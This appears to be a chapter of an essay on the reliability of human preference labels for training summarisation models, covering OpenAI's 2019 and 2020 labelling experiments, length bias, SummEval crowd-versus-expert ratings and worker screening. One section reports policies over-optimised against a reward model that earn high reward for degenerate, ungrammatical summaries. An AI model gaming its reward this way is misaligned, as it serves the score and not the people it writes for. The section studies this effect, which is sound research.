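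The subjectivity of the task also made poor labelling harder to detect. Honest labellers will disagree about whether an accurate summary that misses the point is better than a complete one that gets a name wrong. The researchers themselves agreed with one another on only about 60% of queries, so a few odd choices weren't enough to show that a labeller was careless. Ziegler and colleagues suggested less ambiguous tasks, such as describing what is wrong with a summary. For their next experiment, they planned to collect labels in batches. They would train the policy against a fixed reward model, then send a new set of its summaries to labellers, with enough time between rounds to check the work.

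## The 2020 experiment that retrained the labellers

In the next experiment, Stiennon and colleagues collected labels in batches, but the larger change was in how they treated the labellers. They wanted labels that matched their own judgement of a good summary, so they trained the labellers, paid them by the hour and kept checking their work. On Reddit posts, the preference for simple extracts disappeared. On news articles, labellers again preferred lead-3 to the human-written summaries, and when the researchers looked into why, they largely agreed with them.

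### Teaching the task

The researchers first compared many summaries themselves. They then hired a few labellers to do the same, talked through the disagreements, and wrote instructions for a larger group. According to OpenAI, about 80 contractors eventually worked on the project. They came from the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling companies, and they were paid by the hour, so reading slowly did not reduce their pay.

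The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, with the most important first: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. "Essence" meant how well the summary represented the post, so a summary that accurately copied unimportant sentences would fail on the quality that counted most. The excerpt of the instructions that Stiennon and colleagues print still doesn't mention copying.

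New labellers went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some comparisons, they were immediately shown which summary the researchers had chosen, and why. The team kept those who met minimum requirements for speed and agreement with the researchers. Labellers were paid by the hour, but the speed requirement still gave them some reason to hurry.

Before each comparison, labellers read the two summaries without the post and wrote down what they thought each one meant. The team called these notes "naive interpretations". The notes revealed ambiguities that someone who had just read the post might miss. They probably also made it harder to judge a summary just by searching the post for its phrases, because labellers had to explain the summary first. The labeller then compared the summaries on a nine-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other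 was.

Between 10% and 20% of each labeller's questions came from a shared pool, which let the researchers measure agreement and show labellers where they had differed from others. The researchers occasionally labelled comparisons too. They also answered questions in a chat room, held office hours and video calls, and dismissed the labellers who performed worst.

Labellers' standards can drift over months as they gain experience or as new people join. To detect this, the team made sure most batches included comparisons between a supervised model's summary and the human-written reference summary, and tracked how often labellers chose each. The rate stayed roughly constant. This check would have revealed a growing preference for a quality more common in one kind of summary, but not a change that affected both kinds equally.

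The team didn't test these measures separately, so the experiment can't show whether hourly pay, feedback or the naive interpretations made the difference. The team also changed the models, using larger ones with 1.3 billion or 6.7 billion parameters and training them on human summaries first.

### Agreement with the researchers

Stiennon and colleagues report the agreement rates below, with margins of one standard error. The first row covers pairs of summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, for which the researchers had supplied the most labels.

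| Comparisons | Labeller and researcher | Two labellers | Two researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs from the smaller supervised model | 77 ± 2% | 69 ± 2% | 73 ± 4% |
| Whole training set | 73 ± 3% | 72% | not reported |
| Final evaluation against reference summaries | 73 ± 3% | 73 ± 2% | not reported |

Agreement between labellers and researchers is no lower than the between-group test predicts. In the first row, chance-corrected agreement is 0.37 among labellers and 0.46 among researchers, so the test predicts that a labeller and a researcher will agree 71% of the time. The observed rate is 77%, about two standard errors higher. When two groups judge the same comparisons, agreement between them shouldn't normally exceed the prediction, so the excess probably comes from chance, or from differences in which people and comparisons each rate covers. For the whole training set, the observed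 73% would match the prediction if two researchers agreed about 74% of the time, close to the 73% measured on the subset.

Pooling three labellers' votes raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, which suggests that the labellers mostly made different errors from one another. On pairs of summaries from the smaller supervised model, panels of at least three labellers agreed with a researcher 84% of the time.

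The researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed. Many of their disagreements must have come from something one of them had missed or weighed too quickly, rather than from settled differences in taste. Discussion can also lead one person to defer to another, so the 95% doesn't measure how often they were right.

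The agreement rates are partly circular as evidence of quality. The team kept labellers who agreed with the researchers, explained the researchers' choices to them and dismissed the worst performers, a process that produces high agreement whatever standard the researchers hold. If the researchers had overvalued long summaries, for example, they would have taught the labellers to do the same, and the agreement rates could have been just as high.

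How much this matters depends on what the labels are for. Stiennon and colleagues define the task as writing summaries that are as good as possible "according to our judgments", so by their definition a label is valid if it matches a careful researcher's judgement. Other readers might not want the same summaries, and only people who had no part in the training could show whether they do. OpenAI considers the researchers' standard acceptable for summaries but says that on more contested tasks, people from the affected groups should help to define good behaviour.

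The final results are also less independent than they look, because people from the same pool labelled the training data and judged the trained models. Ziegler and colleagues warned about this in 2019, and their warning still applies. The agreement rates reduce the concern, since on the final evaluation the researchers agreed with labellers as often as labellers agreed with each other.

A few of the 80 labellers did much of the labelling. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (2024) gives counts for the released training comparisons in which supervised models wrote both summaries. The ten most active labellers supplied 23,299 of these, and the 40 most active supplied 38,065. A small, well-trained group is easier to supervise, but any habit a few members share will affect a large part of the data.

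### Whether copying decided the choices

The researchers could have shared a bias with the labellers, so it helps to test surface cues directly. Stiennon and colleagues measured how often simple rules, such as "pick the longer summary", matched a labeller's choice. Each comparison used two summaries from the same model, so a rule couldn't score well just by telling a good model from a bad one. They defined copying, another surface cue, as the length of the longest sequence of word pairs that appears in the same order in the summary and the source, divided by the number of word pairs in the summary.

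| Summaries compared | More copied | Longer | Another labeller's choice | Larger reward model's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, 1.3B supervised | 58.0% | 54.4% | 68.6% | 70.8% |
| Reddit, 6.7B supervised | 56.4% | 56.9% | 70.8% | 69.7% |
| Reddit, 6.7B trained on labels | 52.7% | 55.8% | 60.4% | 62.3% |
| News, 6.7B supervised | 49.6% | 62.4% | 66.9% | 66.5% |

In the first row's comparisons, labellers preferred the more copied summary 58.0% of the time. That is better than chance, but it doesn't prove that they looked for copying. A model that paraphrases badly makes fewer mistakes when it copies, so its more copied summary will tend to be the better one. Suppose it is better in 63% of pairs. A reader who picks the better summary 80% of the time and never thinks about copying would then choose the more copied one in $0.63 \times 0.8 + 0.37 \times 0.2$ of comparisons, or about 58%.

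Labellers who occasionally used the rule could also produce the 58% figure. If they chose by copying alone on 16% of comparisons, and in a way unrelated to copying on the rest, they would match the rule 58% of the time. The figure does rule out labellers like the invented ones described earlier, who matched their cue on 87% of comparisons.

The researchers' own choices help to separate these explanations. If labellers had used a shortcut that the researchers avoided, the rule based on that shortcut should have matched the labellers' choices more often than the researchers'. Neither rule did. The copying rule matched the researchers' choices 62.3% of the time, with a standard error of 4.1 points, and the length rule matched them 55.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for labellers. The margins of error on the researchers' figures leave room for a small effect. The test would also seldom detect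 a labeller who was swayed only by wholesale copying, because two summaries from the same model often copy to a similar degree.

If the labels rewarded copying for its own sake, every policy trained on them should also have copied more. The table gives the average overlap between summaries and their sources, using the same measure.

| Overlap with the source | Reddit, 1.3B | Reddit, 6.7B | News, 1.3B | News, 6.7B |
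|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised on Reddit summaries | 49.0% | 48.9% | 59.5% | 56.9% |
| Then trained on labels | 53.3% | 46.0% | 64.8% | 51.2% |

Training on labels increased copying in the smaller model and reduced it in the larger one. Perhaps the smaller model paraphrased less reliably and so gained more by staying close to the post, while the larger one could reword it safely. Stiennon and colleagues don't test this, and the difference might partly be luck, since there was only one final policy of each size. Still, a strong preference for copied text among the labellers would probably have increased copying in both models, because the two reward models learned from the same labels.

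These numbers aren't comparable to the 2019 rates, which counted whole copied sentences. The modest copying also doesn't show by itself that the new labels were better, since the 2019 combined model rarely copied from Reddit posts even with the old labels.

The choice of summaries given to labellers may be a more important difference. The 2019 training queries contained no human-written summaries. In the 2020 data, about 44% of the training comparisons were between a human-written reference summary and a model's, based on a count from the paper's list of sources. The reward model could therefore learn directly how labellers valued human writing.

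### The pull of longer summaries

Length had a clearer influence than copying. The human summaries that the supervised models imitated ran from 24 to 48 tokens, and labellers tended to prefer longer summaries. OpenAI reports that the policy adapted by writing close to the maximum length. Its 6.7-billion-parameter version beat the human summaries on 70% of posts.

To estimate how much of this came from length, the team fitted a logistic regression to the comparisons:

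$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\left(\theta_A - \theta_B + \gamma \log\frac{\ell_A}{\ell_B}\right)$$

Here $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the strengths of the two models that wrote the summaries, $\ell_A$ and $\ell_B$ are the summaries' lengths, and $\gamma$ is the effect of length. Setting the logarithm to zero gives the predicted win rate for summaries of equal length, which lowers the 70% to 65%. Length also accounted for about a third of the larger policy's advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

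Those five points should not be treated as pure bias, because a 45-token summary has room for facts that a 25-token summary must leave out, and labellers' ratings of coverage rose and fell closely with their overall ratings. The regression removes credit for extra content along with any credit for length alone. It also assumes that length helps every model equally, which the news ratings contradict. In those ratings, an extra 100 characters was associated with a gain of 1.28 points on a seven-point scale for the smaller policy trained on labels, but only 0.14 for the human summaries.

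The reward models favoured longer summaries more than people did. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers edit summaries to improve them, then had other labellers and the reward models choose between the original and edited versions, with nothing to show which was which. The figures below come from the paper's appendix.

| Preferred the improved version | Shorter after editing | Longer after editing |
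|---|---|---|
| Labellers | 76.2% | 88.6% |
| 6.7B reward model | 66.0% | 89.2% |
| 1.3B reward model | 63.6% | 86.8% |

The main text gives slightly different numbers for shorter edits, 62.6% for the larger reward model and 76.4% for people, and doesn't explain the difference. With either set of numbers, the reward model matches people when an improvement adds words and falls 10 to 14 points behind when it removes them. The overall averages imply that labellers asked to improve a summary made it longer about three-quarters of the time. A reward model trained on such people's choices is likely to associate length with quality, but it applies the association even where a careful reader would see that the shorter version is better.

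Length does not obviously indicate which summary labellers preferred. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reports that chosen summaries in the released comparisons had a median of 32 tokens and rejected ones 30, a difference that a labeller scanning a few pairs would hardly notice.

### Lead-3 wins on news again

On news articles, the retrained labellers still preferred lead-3 to the human-written summaries, as labellers had in 2019. They rated lead-3 at 6.23 out of 7 on average and the human-written summaries at 5.54. If poor labelling had been the only cause of this preference, retraining should have weakened or removed it, so the researchers checked whether the labellers had made a mistake.

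Part of the gap came from length, since lead-3 summaries averaged 475 characters and the human summaries 314. Among lead-3 summaries, ratings rose by 0.34 points for each extra 100 characters. At that rate, cutting lead-3 to the length of the human summaries would lower its rating to $6.23 - 1.61 \times 0.34 = 5.68$, still slightly ahead. Length explains less of the gap if the human summaries are lengthened instead. Their ratings rose by only 0.14 points per 100 characters, so matching lead-3's length would raise them only to 5.77, leaving two-thirds of the gap unexplained.

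The researchers then went through a sample of 143 cases. In 20 of them, labellers had rated lead-3 at least three points above the human summary, while the reverse happened in only seven. Leaving out those 20 would have closed most of the gap by improving the human summaries' relative score by about half a point. The researchers found that the labellers' written explanations for their ratings made sense.

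Thirteen of the 20 human summaries left out a key point of the article, and ten contained information that wasn't in it. This is probably because the dataset's "summaries" are highlights from news sites, which editors often wrote for readers who had already seen the headline, and the dataset doesn't include the headlines. One article reports that a Dutch firm hired pole-dancing robots to draw people to an event in London. The highlights describe the robots' car parts and camera heads and name the artist who built them, but mention neither the firm nor the event. A labeller gave the highlights 3 out of 7 and gave lead-3, the article's first three sentences, full marks.

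The added information may well have been true. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compares human summaries with those of language models by checking their claims against outside sources with four automatic methods, and the human summaries scored higher on all four. People more often add outside facts to give context, while models more often invent them, so a check against the source alone penalises human writers more heavily. The 2020 labellers were right to mark down unsupported statements, since their instructions defined accuracy by what the source contained, but their low marks don't show that the statements were false.

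The audit is limited because the researchers counted faults only in the 20 most lopsided cases and judged the ratings with the labellers' explanations in front of them, which would make agreement easier. They don't report how often they would have chosen lead-3 without that help. Still, anyone can check a summary against its article for missing key points and unsupported facts, and these faults give careful readers a reason to prefer the article's opening sentences.

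### Simple extracts fail on Reddit

On Reddit posts, labellers had chosen lead-3 over 97% of human summaries in 2019, but in 2020 they rated simple extracts poorly. In one post, someone asks how to stop a boyfriend's gaming from ruining his studies and the relationship. In the first two sentences, the poster greets Reddit and says that the couple have been together for a year and "it has been great". A labeller gave this two-sentence extract 7 for accuracy, 1 for coverage and 2 overall, and gave the human summary 7 for everything. In two other examples from Stiennon and colleagues, the opening two sentences also got 7 for accuracy but only 1 and 3 overall.

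These labellers could clearly tell an accurate summary from a good one. The reward models learned to do this too, but less reliably. The larger one scored the human summary above lead-3 on 56% of posts, and above three random sentences from the post on only 60%. Neither model had trained on labelled extracts like these. Three whole sentences will also often be longer than a human summary, so the preference for length may have raised the extracts' scores.

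The human summaries had improved too. Stiennon and colleagues kept only posts from forums that a general reader could understand, then dropped summaries that were too short, too long, profane or merely updates. The second step would have removed the seven-word summary of the post about the singer. It left 123,169 of 287,790 posts, or 43%.

However, better reference summaries can't explain the whole reversal. Suppose 43% of the 2019 summaries would have passed the same filter. Only 3% of all the human summaries beat lead-3 that year, so even if all of those were in the better 43%, lead-3 still beat at least 93% of that group. The labellers or their instructions must have differed in some way, unless the 2019 posts were very unlike the later ones.

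For news, the 2019 preference for lead-3 isn't evidence of a shortcut, because trained, hourly-paid labellers shared it and there were good reasons for it. For Reddit, the preference looks much more like a product of how the first group worked, which makes OpenAI's original suspicion more plausible than it was on the 2019 evidence alone. Giving the new labellers the old comparisons would have been a cleaner test. Without that, the effect of changing the labellers can't be separated from the effects of changing the posts, the instructions and the form of the question, since labellers rated the extracts in 2020 but compared them directly with other summaries in 2019.

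### Better summaries are harder to compare

Labellers agreed less often when they compared two summaries by the trained policy. Two labellers made the same choice 60.4% of the time, or 0.21 after correction for chance. The standard error is 5.9 points, so this figure alone is weak evidence of a decline from the 70.8% agreement on summaries by the supervised model of the same size. But the researchers also found such pairs the hardest and agreed on only about 65% of them.

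This doesn't necessarily mean that labellers had become careless, because the policy's summaries were mostly good, and two good summaries of the same post are harder to choose between. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also argues that agreement depends heavily on the difference in quality between the two texts. Labels therefore become least reliable on the summaries that the next round of training would need to improve.

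When the quality signal is weak, a cue that labellers share, such as length, can also have more influence on their choices. Panels of three or more labellers chose the longer of the policy's summaries 80% of the time, while single labellers did so only 55.8% of the time. If labellers voted independently at the single-labeller rate, a panel of three would choose the longer summary only about 59% of the time. But the panel figure has a standard error of 8.9 points, which implies a sample of about 20 comparisons, and those may have been unusual. That is too few to show that length became the deciding factor as the summaries improved, but the effect would be worth measuring on a larger sample.

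The team tried discarding the noisiest labels. For each labeller, they estimated the confidence level above which labels should match the researchers' 80% of the time. Labels below that level improved the reward model less than the others did, but the model still performed better with them than without them. Leaving out the labellers with the poorest agreement didn't help either. Random errors tend to cancel out over many comparisons, and discarding a label also discards the information in it. Any gain from cleaner data therefore had to outweigh the loss of volume, although doubling the number of labels raised the reward model's accuracy by only about 1.1 percentage points.

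This result is useful to anyone with noisy labels, but it concerns random error. The team judged the reward model against other labels, so if the same cue had influenced all the labels, filtering it out of the training data would have made the model look worse.

Labellers seemed to know when they were unsure. Stiennon and colleagues describe a confidence scale on which 1 and 9 both mean high confidence, but in opposite summaries. Huang and colleagues trained their own reward models on the released data and checked how well the models predicted held-out labels at each point on the scale. Their largest model was right on 80% of the labels marked 1 and 77% of those marked 9, but on only 58% to 59% of those marked 4 or 6. Huang and colleagues took 1 to mean very low confidence and found its high accuracy puzzling, but Stiennon and colleagues' description of the scale probably explains it.

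The same analysis found large differences between batches of labels, with the smallest reward model's accuracy ranging from 51%, about chance, to 77%. Those batches contained summaries from many different models, so the spread may reflect how hard the comparisons were rather than how well people labelled them. Huang and colleagues also trained on 92,858 comparisons, although the 2020 paper reports 64,832. The release may list repeated judgements of the same pair separately. They tested how predictable the labels are, but checking whether the labels are right would require rereading the posts.

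### When the reward model and the labellers part ways

Even with good labels, training a policy too hard against the reward model can make its summaries worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, using weaker and weaker KL penalties, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with the human-written ones. A little optimisation improved the summaries. With more, the reward model predicted further gains, but labellers preferred the policy's summaries less often. Eventually, the higher the predicted score, the less likely labellers were to prefer the policy's summary.

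The final policies had KL divergences of 14 and 18 from their starting models. When the divergence reached about 250, the policy wrote in strange, ungrammatical English. Its summary of a question from a 28-year-old who wanted to take up gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and continued with complaints about harm to his fitness and a plea for help. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent used nearly the same phrases. The summaries still conveyed the rough topic of each post, which may be part of why the reward model gave them high scores.

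Huang and colleagues ran into the same problem in their reproduction. Two of their smallest policies drifted to divergences of about 50 and 85 and earned more reward than the others, even after the penalty. One learned behaviour was running all the words of a sentence together without spaces. GPT-3.5, the language model used as a judge instead of people, preferred these policies' summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

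The 2020 labellers disliked the over-optimised summaries. The reward model had gone wrong on a kind of text that nobody had asked them to judge, so new labels from them could have corrected it. In 2019, by contrast, labellers liked the copying that the policy had learned, so more labels from the same people would only have reinforced it.

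## Crowd workers and experts rating the same news summaries

The 2020 labellers agreed with OpenAI's researchers partly because the researchers had taught them how to judge. Many projects skip the teaching and hire crowd workers, who take small paid jobs from an online marketplace. In one large comparison, crowd workers agreed moderately well with one another but hardly at all with experts.

In *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky*, Gillick and Liu (2010) repeated the evaluation used at the Text Analysis Conference, a research contest for summarisation systems, with Amazon Mechanical Turk workers instead of experts. The workers ranked the systems differently from the experts. According to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, the workers were better at judging a summary's language than its content, and their overall scores followed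 their language scores much more closely than the experts' did. Workers who judge this way would give a high mark to a well-written but misleading summary.

### Five crowd workers and three experts

Ten years later, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020), in *SummEval*, ran a much more detailed comparison. They took 100 articles from the CNN/Daily Mail dataset, which OpenAI had also used, and collected summaries of each from 16 systems. Five crowd workers and three experts scored each of the 1,600 summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities:

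- coherence, or whether the sentences build into a well-organised whole
- consistency, or whether the article supports every statement
- fluency, or whether each sentence is well formed
- relevance, or whether the summary picks out the important content and leaves out the rest.

Each crowd worker had completed at least 10,000 approved tasks on Mechanical Turk with an approval rate of 97% or more, and they earned about $12 an hour on average. All three experts had written about summarisation, two in conference papers and one in an undergraduate thesis. Both groups followed the same instructions and could see the article as they scored.

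Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.49 among the crowd workers and 0.41 among the experts, so reliability alone would favour the crowd workers. But their scores barely predicted the experts' scores. When Fabbri and colleagues averaged each group's scores for every summary, the correlation between the two groups' averages was close to zero.

The experts then rechecked their largest disagreements in a second round, and their alpha rose to 0.71. Later researchers have tended to use these expert scores and ignore the crowd's. *HaRiM+* (Son, Park and colleagues, 2022), for example, tested an automatic measure of summary quality against the expert scores only, and cites several other papers that did the same. Fabbri and colleagues considered both the crowd workers' alpha of 0.49 and the experts' first-round alpha too low to be acceptable. But a developer could have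 learned from a low alpha only that the crowd scores were noisy, not that they were almost unrelated to the experts' scores.

### A repeated word and a false statement

Fabbri and colleagues print a table of some of the summaries with the average scores from crowd workers and experts. Three of them describe a soldier of the Queen's Guard who slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace. One is clear and accurate. Another is fluent but includes the claim that "the entire incident was caught on a manhole cover". The third is accurate but repetitive, with the phrase "caught on camera camera camera". The table also has a human-written reference summary about an aircraft over the Baltic Sea, which begins "the incident occurred on april 7" without ever explaining what the incident was.

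| Expert score / crowd score | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guard, clear and accurate | 5.0 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 3.8 | 5.0 / 3.4 | 5.0 / 3.8 |
| Guard, false statement | 2.7 / 3.2 | 2.0 / 3.4 | 4.7 / 3.4 | 3.7 / 4.0 |
| Guard, repeated words | 3.3 / 3.0 | 5.0 / 3.2 | 1.7 / 2.8 | 4.3 / 3.2 |
| Baltic reference summary | 2.0 / 4.0 | 1.7 / 3.4 | 3.0 / 4.2 | 2.3 / 3.6 |

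The experts identified what was wrong with each summary, giving the false statement a 2.0 for consistency and the repeated words a 1.7 for fluency. The crowd workers gave the repetitive summary a lower mark for consistency than the false one, and Fabbri and colleagues conclude that the workers had recorded a fault of language as a fault of fact. But the gap is only 0.2, which is equivalent to one point from one of the five workers. The workers also gave the repetitive summary their lowest fluency mark, so they did notice what kind of fault it had. Their dislike of it seems to have lowered all its scores, including those for qualities the repetition hadn't affected.

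Across the data, the crowd workers' scores varied by much the same amount on all four qualities, and Fabbri and colleagues suggest that each worker's overall impression may have influenced the separate scores. That alone wouldn't be a problem for preference labels, because a labeller who picks the better of two summaries is supposed to give an overall verdict. But the labels then depend on what shapes that impression. Averaged over the four qualities, the crowd workers gave the false summary 3.5, hardly less than the 3.6 they gave the flawless one, and the repetitive summary about 3.1. The experts rated the repetitive summary above the false one, by 3.6 to 3.3. If each group had chosen between those two summaries using these averages, they would have given opposite preference labels, and the crowd's label would have trained a reward model to penalise a repeated word more than a false statement.

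The team picked these few examples as illustrations, so they can't show how common the problem was. The instructions may also have contributed. Dai, Karimi and Fang (2024), in *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics*, point out that the definition of consistency asked raters to consider whether the summary reproduced all the facts accurately. A worker who took "all" literally would mark down an accurate summary for leaving things out, which might explain the 3.8 for the flawless one. The experts would have known from their own research what the term meant. If so, the workers needed a better explanation of the term, and reading more slowly would not have helped.

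### Agreement without validity

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, recalculated the agreement for each quality separately. They used a version of alpha that treats the scores as ranks, and they measured agreement between the groups using only pairs of one expert and one crowd worker. Among crowd workers, alpha was between 0.48 and 0.51 on every quality. Among experts, it was 0.798 on consistency, 0.588 on fluency and 0.398 on relevance. Between the groups, it was highest on relevance, at 0.247.

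The crowd workers therefore agreed with one another about relevance more than the experts did, but agreement between the two groups was much lower than agreement within either. The workers can't have been scoring at random, because then they wouldn't have agreed with one another. They must have been responding to the same thing in the summaries, and it was mostly different from what the experts were scoring.

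Under the between-group test, alpha between the crowd workers and experts should have been about 0.45 on relevance and at least 0.62 on consistency if both groups had been judging the same quality with different amounts of noise. These figures are only a rough guide to the size of the gap, because the test was derived for choices between options. The crowd workers also often scored more harshly than the experts, as with the flawless summary, which could lower alpha even if both groups ranked the summaries in the same order.

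A correlation avoids that difficulty because it doesn't change if one group marks everything a point lower. It should also have been high, because averaging removes much of the noise. Applying the Spearman–Brown formula to the overall alphas gives a reliability of about 0.83 for the average of five crowd workers and 0.88 for the average of three experts after their second round. If both averages measured the same quality, they should correlate at about 0.85, or 0.75 using the experts' first-round alpha. Fabbri and colleagues found almost no correlation. That is hard to reconcile with an alpha of 0.247 on relevance, which implies some relationship, but they report one correlation for all the scores, and the groups agreed most on relevance. Both the correlation and the relevance alpha are far below what a shared standard would produce.

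Neither analysis identifies what the crowd workers had in common. Gillick and Liu's result suggests that the workers scored how smoothly a summary read. If so, their scores should have matched the experts' fluency scores. They didn't, but the experts gave most systems nearly full marks for fluency, which left little variation to match. The near-zero correlation also means that whatever guided the crowd workers had almost no connection with quality as the experts saw it. An ordinary shortcut would have produced a higher correlation. The invented labellers described earlier followed a cue on 70% of comparisons, and their chance-corrected agreement with experts was 0.26 because the cue was right more often than not.

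### How the second round raised the experts' agreement

The experts' final alpha of 0.71 isn't comparable with the crowd workers' 0.49, because only the experts could revise their scores. If two experts' scores differed by more than two points and the third expert was within a point of one of them, the outlier had to check their score. If there was no clear outlier, all three checked theirs. They could see one another's scores while checking. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledge that this could pull the new scores towards the old average, and encouraged the experts to remain critical and discuss difficult cases.

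Some of these changes must have corrected real slips. But the procedure would have raised alpha even if it had corrected nothing, because this version of alpha squares the gap between two scores, so large gaps count for far more than small ones. In an invented example, two experts give the same score to 60 of 100 summaries, differ by one point on 30 and differ by three points on ten. The ten large gaps contribute 90 of the 120 units of squared disagreement. If the experts narrow each of those gaps to one point, the total falls to 40, and an alpha of 0.41 rises to about 0.80 if the disagreement expected by chance stays the same. Changing scores on a tenth of the summaries would have nearly doubled alpha, whether the experts moved towards the right score or away from it.

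The rule also put pressure on whoever was in the minority. If only one expert had spotted a false statement, that expert would be told to look again, and could then persuade the others or decide that two colleagues were unlikely to be wrong.

*LLMs as Architects and Critics for Multi-Source Opinion Summarization* (2025) describes a similar procedure with an even stronger guarantee of agreement. Three raters with experience of opinion summarisation scored product summaries on seven qualities, then discussed every score that differed by two points or more until the gap was no more than one. Average agreement rose from 0.70 to 0.86. Because the procedure required raters to resolve large disagreements, the rise is little evidence that the scores improved. Another expert who took no part in the discussion could test this by scoring the same summaries alone. If discussion made the scores more accurate,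 this expert should agree more with the revised scores than with the original ones.

### What the experts made of copied text

The SummEval experts' scores also bear on the dispute over copying. They rated lead-3, the first three sentences of the article, above the human-written reference summaries on all four qualities, including coherence (4.16 to 3.26) and relevance (4.14 to 3.77). OpenAI had not trained these experts, so their scores independently support its finding that careful readers can have good reasons to prefer lead-3 on news. Their reasons were also similar to those OpenAI found. Many reference summaries contained links or teasers for other articles, and many were bullet points run together into a paragraph.

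The experts don't seem to have rewarded copying for its own sake. Fabbri and colleagues ranked the systems by the average length of the passages they copied, then compared that ranking with the experts' rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was 0.65 for consistency, 0.29 for relevance and 0.16 for coherence, and with so few systems the last two could easily be chance. We would expect this pattern if the experts gave copied text credit for being accurate but not for being well chosen or well organised. The team left the crowd scores out of this analysis because of doubts about their quality, but released them, so anyone could check whether the crowd workers rewarded copying more widely.

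### Screening workers for agreement

Zhang and colleagues screened 200 Mechanical Turk workers to find good labellers before paying them for a large job, and 12 passed. All 200 had more than 1,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 99%. In the qualification stage, the workers studied definitions and examples of six qualities and restated the instructions in their own words. They then gave yes-or-no ratings to summaries of three documents. The last document contained a highlighted instruction to ignore the task and select particular answers, which 62 workers missed. Only eight workers matched all of the researchers' ratings, and another 18 made one mistake.

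Those 26 could go on to an endurance stage, which took about an hour. It involved scoring 40 summaries from 1 to 10 on how well each captured the important information. Nineteen started and 12 finished, with an alpha of 0.40.

One of the 12 workers agreed much less with the others. According to the team's records, this worker usually submitted scores before a person reading 130 words a minute could have finished the article. Many people read silently faster than that, so speed alone doesn't prove carelessness, but alpha rose to 0.45 without this worker's scores. Similar timing records could have helped OpenAI test its suspicion in 2019 that labellers were hurrying.

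Zhang and colleagues then gave the 12 workers a different task. For each of 30 reference summaries, they scored how much information it shared with each of four other summaries. Eight workers finished, with an alpha of 0.53. When 276 unscreened workers did the same task, their alpha was 0.08. Taking the median score of five unscreened workers at a time raised that only to 0.19, and dropping those who had answered quickly or done few tasks made almost no difference. Screening had found more reliable labellers, at a cost of about $43 each.

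Screening did not clearly make the workers' ratings more accurate. On 50 ratings that experts also made, the correlation between the screened workers and the experts was 0.03 (95% confidence interval −0.61 to 0.65). Eight workers recruited through CloudResearch, a service that vets crowd workers, had a similar correlation with the experts, 0.08. The two groups of workers' scores correlated significantly with each other, so a separately recruited group could reproduce the screened workers' judgements, even though neither group had been shown to match the experts.

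As the team says, the interval is too wide to rule out a fairly strong relationship between the workers' ratings and the experts'. It is about as wide as ten ratings would give. Fifty independent ratings would normally give an interval of about −0.25 to 0.31, which would be much stronger evidence that the workers and the experts disagreed. The experts' judgements were noisy too, with an alpha of 0.52, but they were consistent enough for the language model GPT-4 to correlate with them at 0.83.

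Some individual scores suggest that the workers may have shared a misunderstanding. In one example, the reference summary included the remark that it is rare for a chief executive not to speak to the press, and the summary being compared with it was "Chinese entrepreneurs are a familiar sight." Raters had to judge whether the reference contained all the information in that sentence. The experts gave it 1 out of 5, while the median score from both groups of workers was 5. If the workers misread the question in the same way, selecting those who agreed with one another would not have removed the error. Zhang and colleagues recommend also checking for correctness when screening workers.

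Checking whether raters are right requires questions with known answers. *LongEval* (2023) reports that experienced Mechanical Turk workers detected errors planted in summaries with 62% accuracy, while freelancers with professional writing experience reached 90%. The freelancers were not summarisation researchers, which suggests that people can judge a summary's accuracy well without that background.

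### Readers, specialists and newer models

The summaries in SummEval came from systems published between 2017 and 2019, and many had faults that any attentive reader could find. More recent comparisons often use specialist texts and better models, and experts aren't always the best judges in them.

In *A Human-in-the-Loop Corpus for LLM-Based Simplification of Scientific Summaries* (2026), readers trained in other sciences compared summaries of research with versions that a language model had simplified. They found the simplified version easier to understand in 73 of 92 judgements. But the model had sometimes replaced technical terms such as "NP-hard" with vaguer wording, which made the text easier to read but less precise, so experts edited its versions to restore the scientific meaning. The readers could judge whether the text was clear to them, but they may not have known enough to notice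 that its meaning had changed, so their preference labels would provide little or no check on accuracy.

*Leveraging Large Language Models for Zero-shot Lay Summarisation in Biomedicine and Beyond* (2025) also used both lay people and experts to judge summaries that explain research papers to the public. As the models got larger, lay people increasingly preferred summaries produced by the two-stage method it tested. Automatic scores such as ROUGE did not capture some of what these readers liked. Experts would have been poor substitutes for the lay people, because an expert has little need of a lay summary and may not notice which sentences a newcomer can't follow.

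Specialists can also prefer a summary that they don't think an expert wrote. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), specialists saw one summary by an expert and three by language models, and tried to identify the expert's. They were right in 32 of 50 attempts (64%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing. They associated expert writing with qualities such as focus, completeness and good references. Yet several noted that the summary they had attributed to an expert wasn't always the most helpful. One preferred a summary by GPT-4o because it gave the range of doses. Two of the models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, date from 2024, so summaries by newer models might be harder to tell from an expert's.

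Dai and colleagues object more generally to treating experts as the standard. In most studies of news summaries, an "expert" is someone experienced in summarisation or language research, not a journalist or a regular reader of news. The guidelines reflect that background. They use error categories such as "Discourse Link Error", which help developers diagnose their systems but may mean little to readers. Dai and colleagues want people who write and use summaries to help write the guidelines and rate the summaries. They also cite an argument that bullet points, which raters mark down for poor coherence, may be adequate on a news website. Some of the low scores that SummEval's raters gave the reference summaries could reflect a preference for connected prose that the original readers didn't share.

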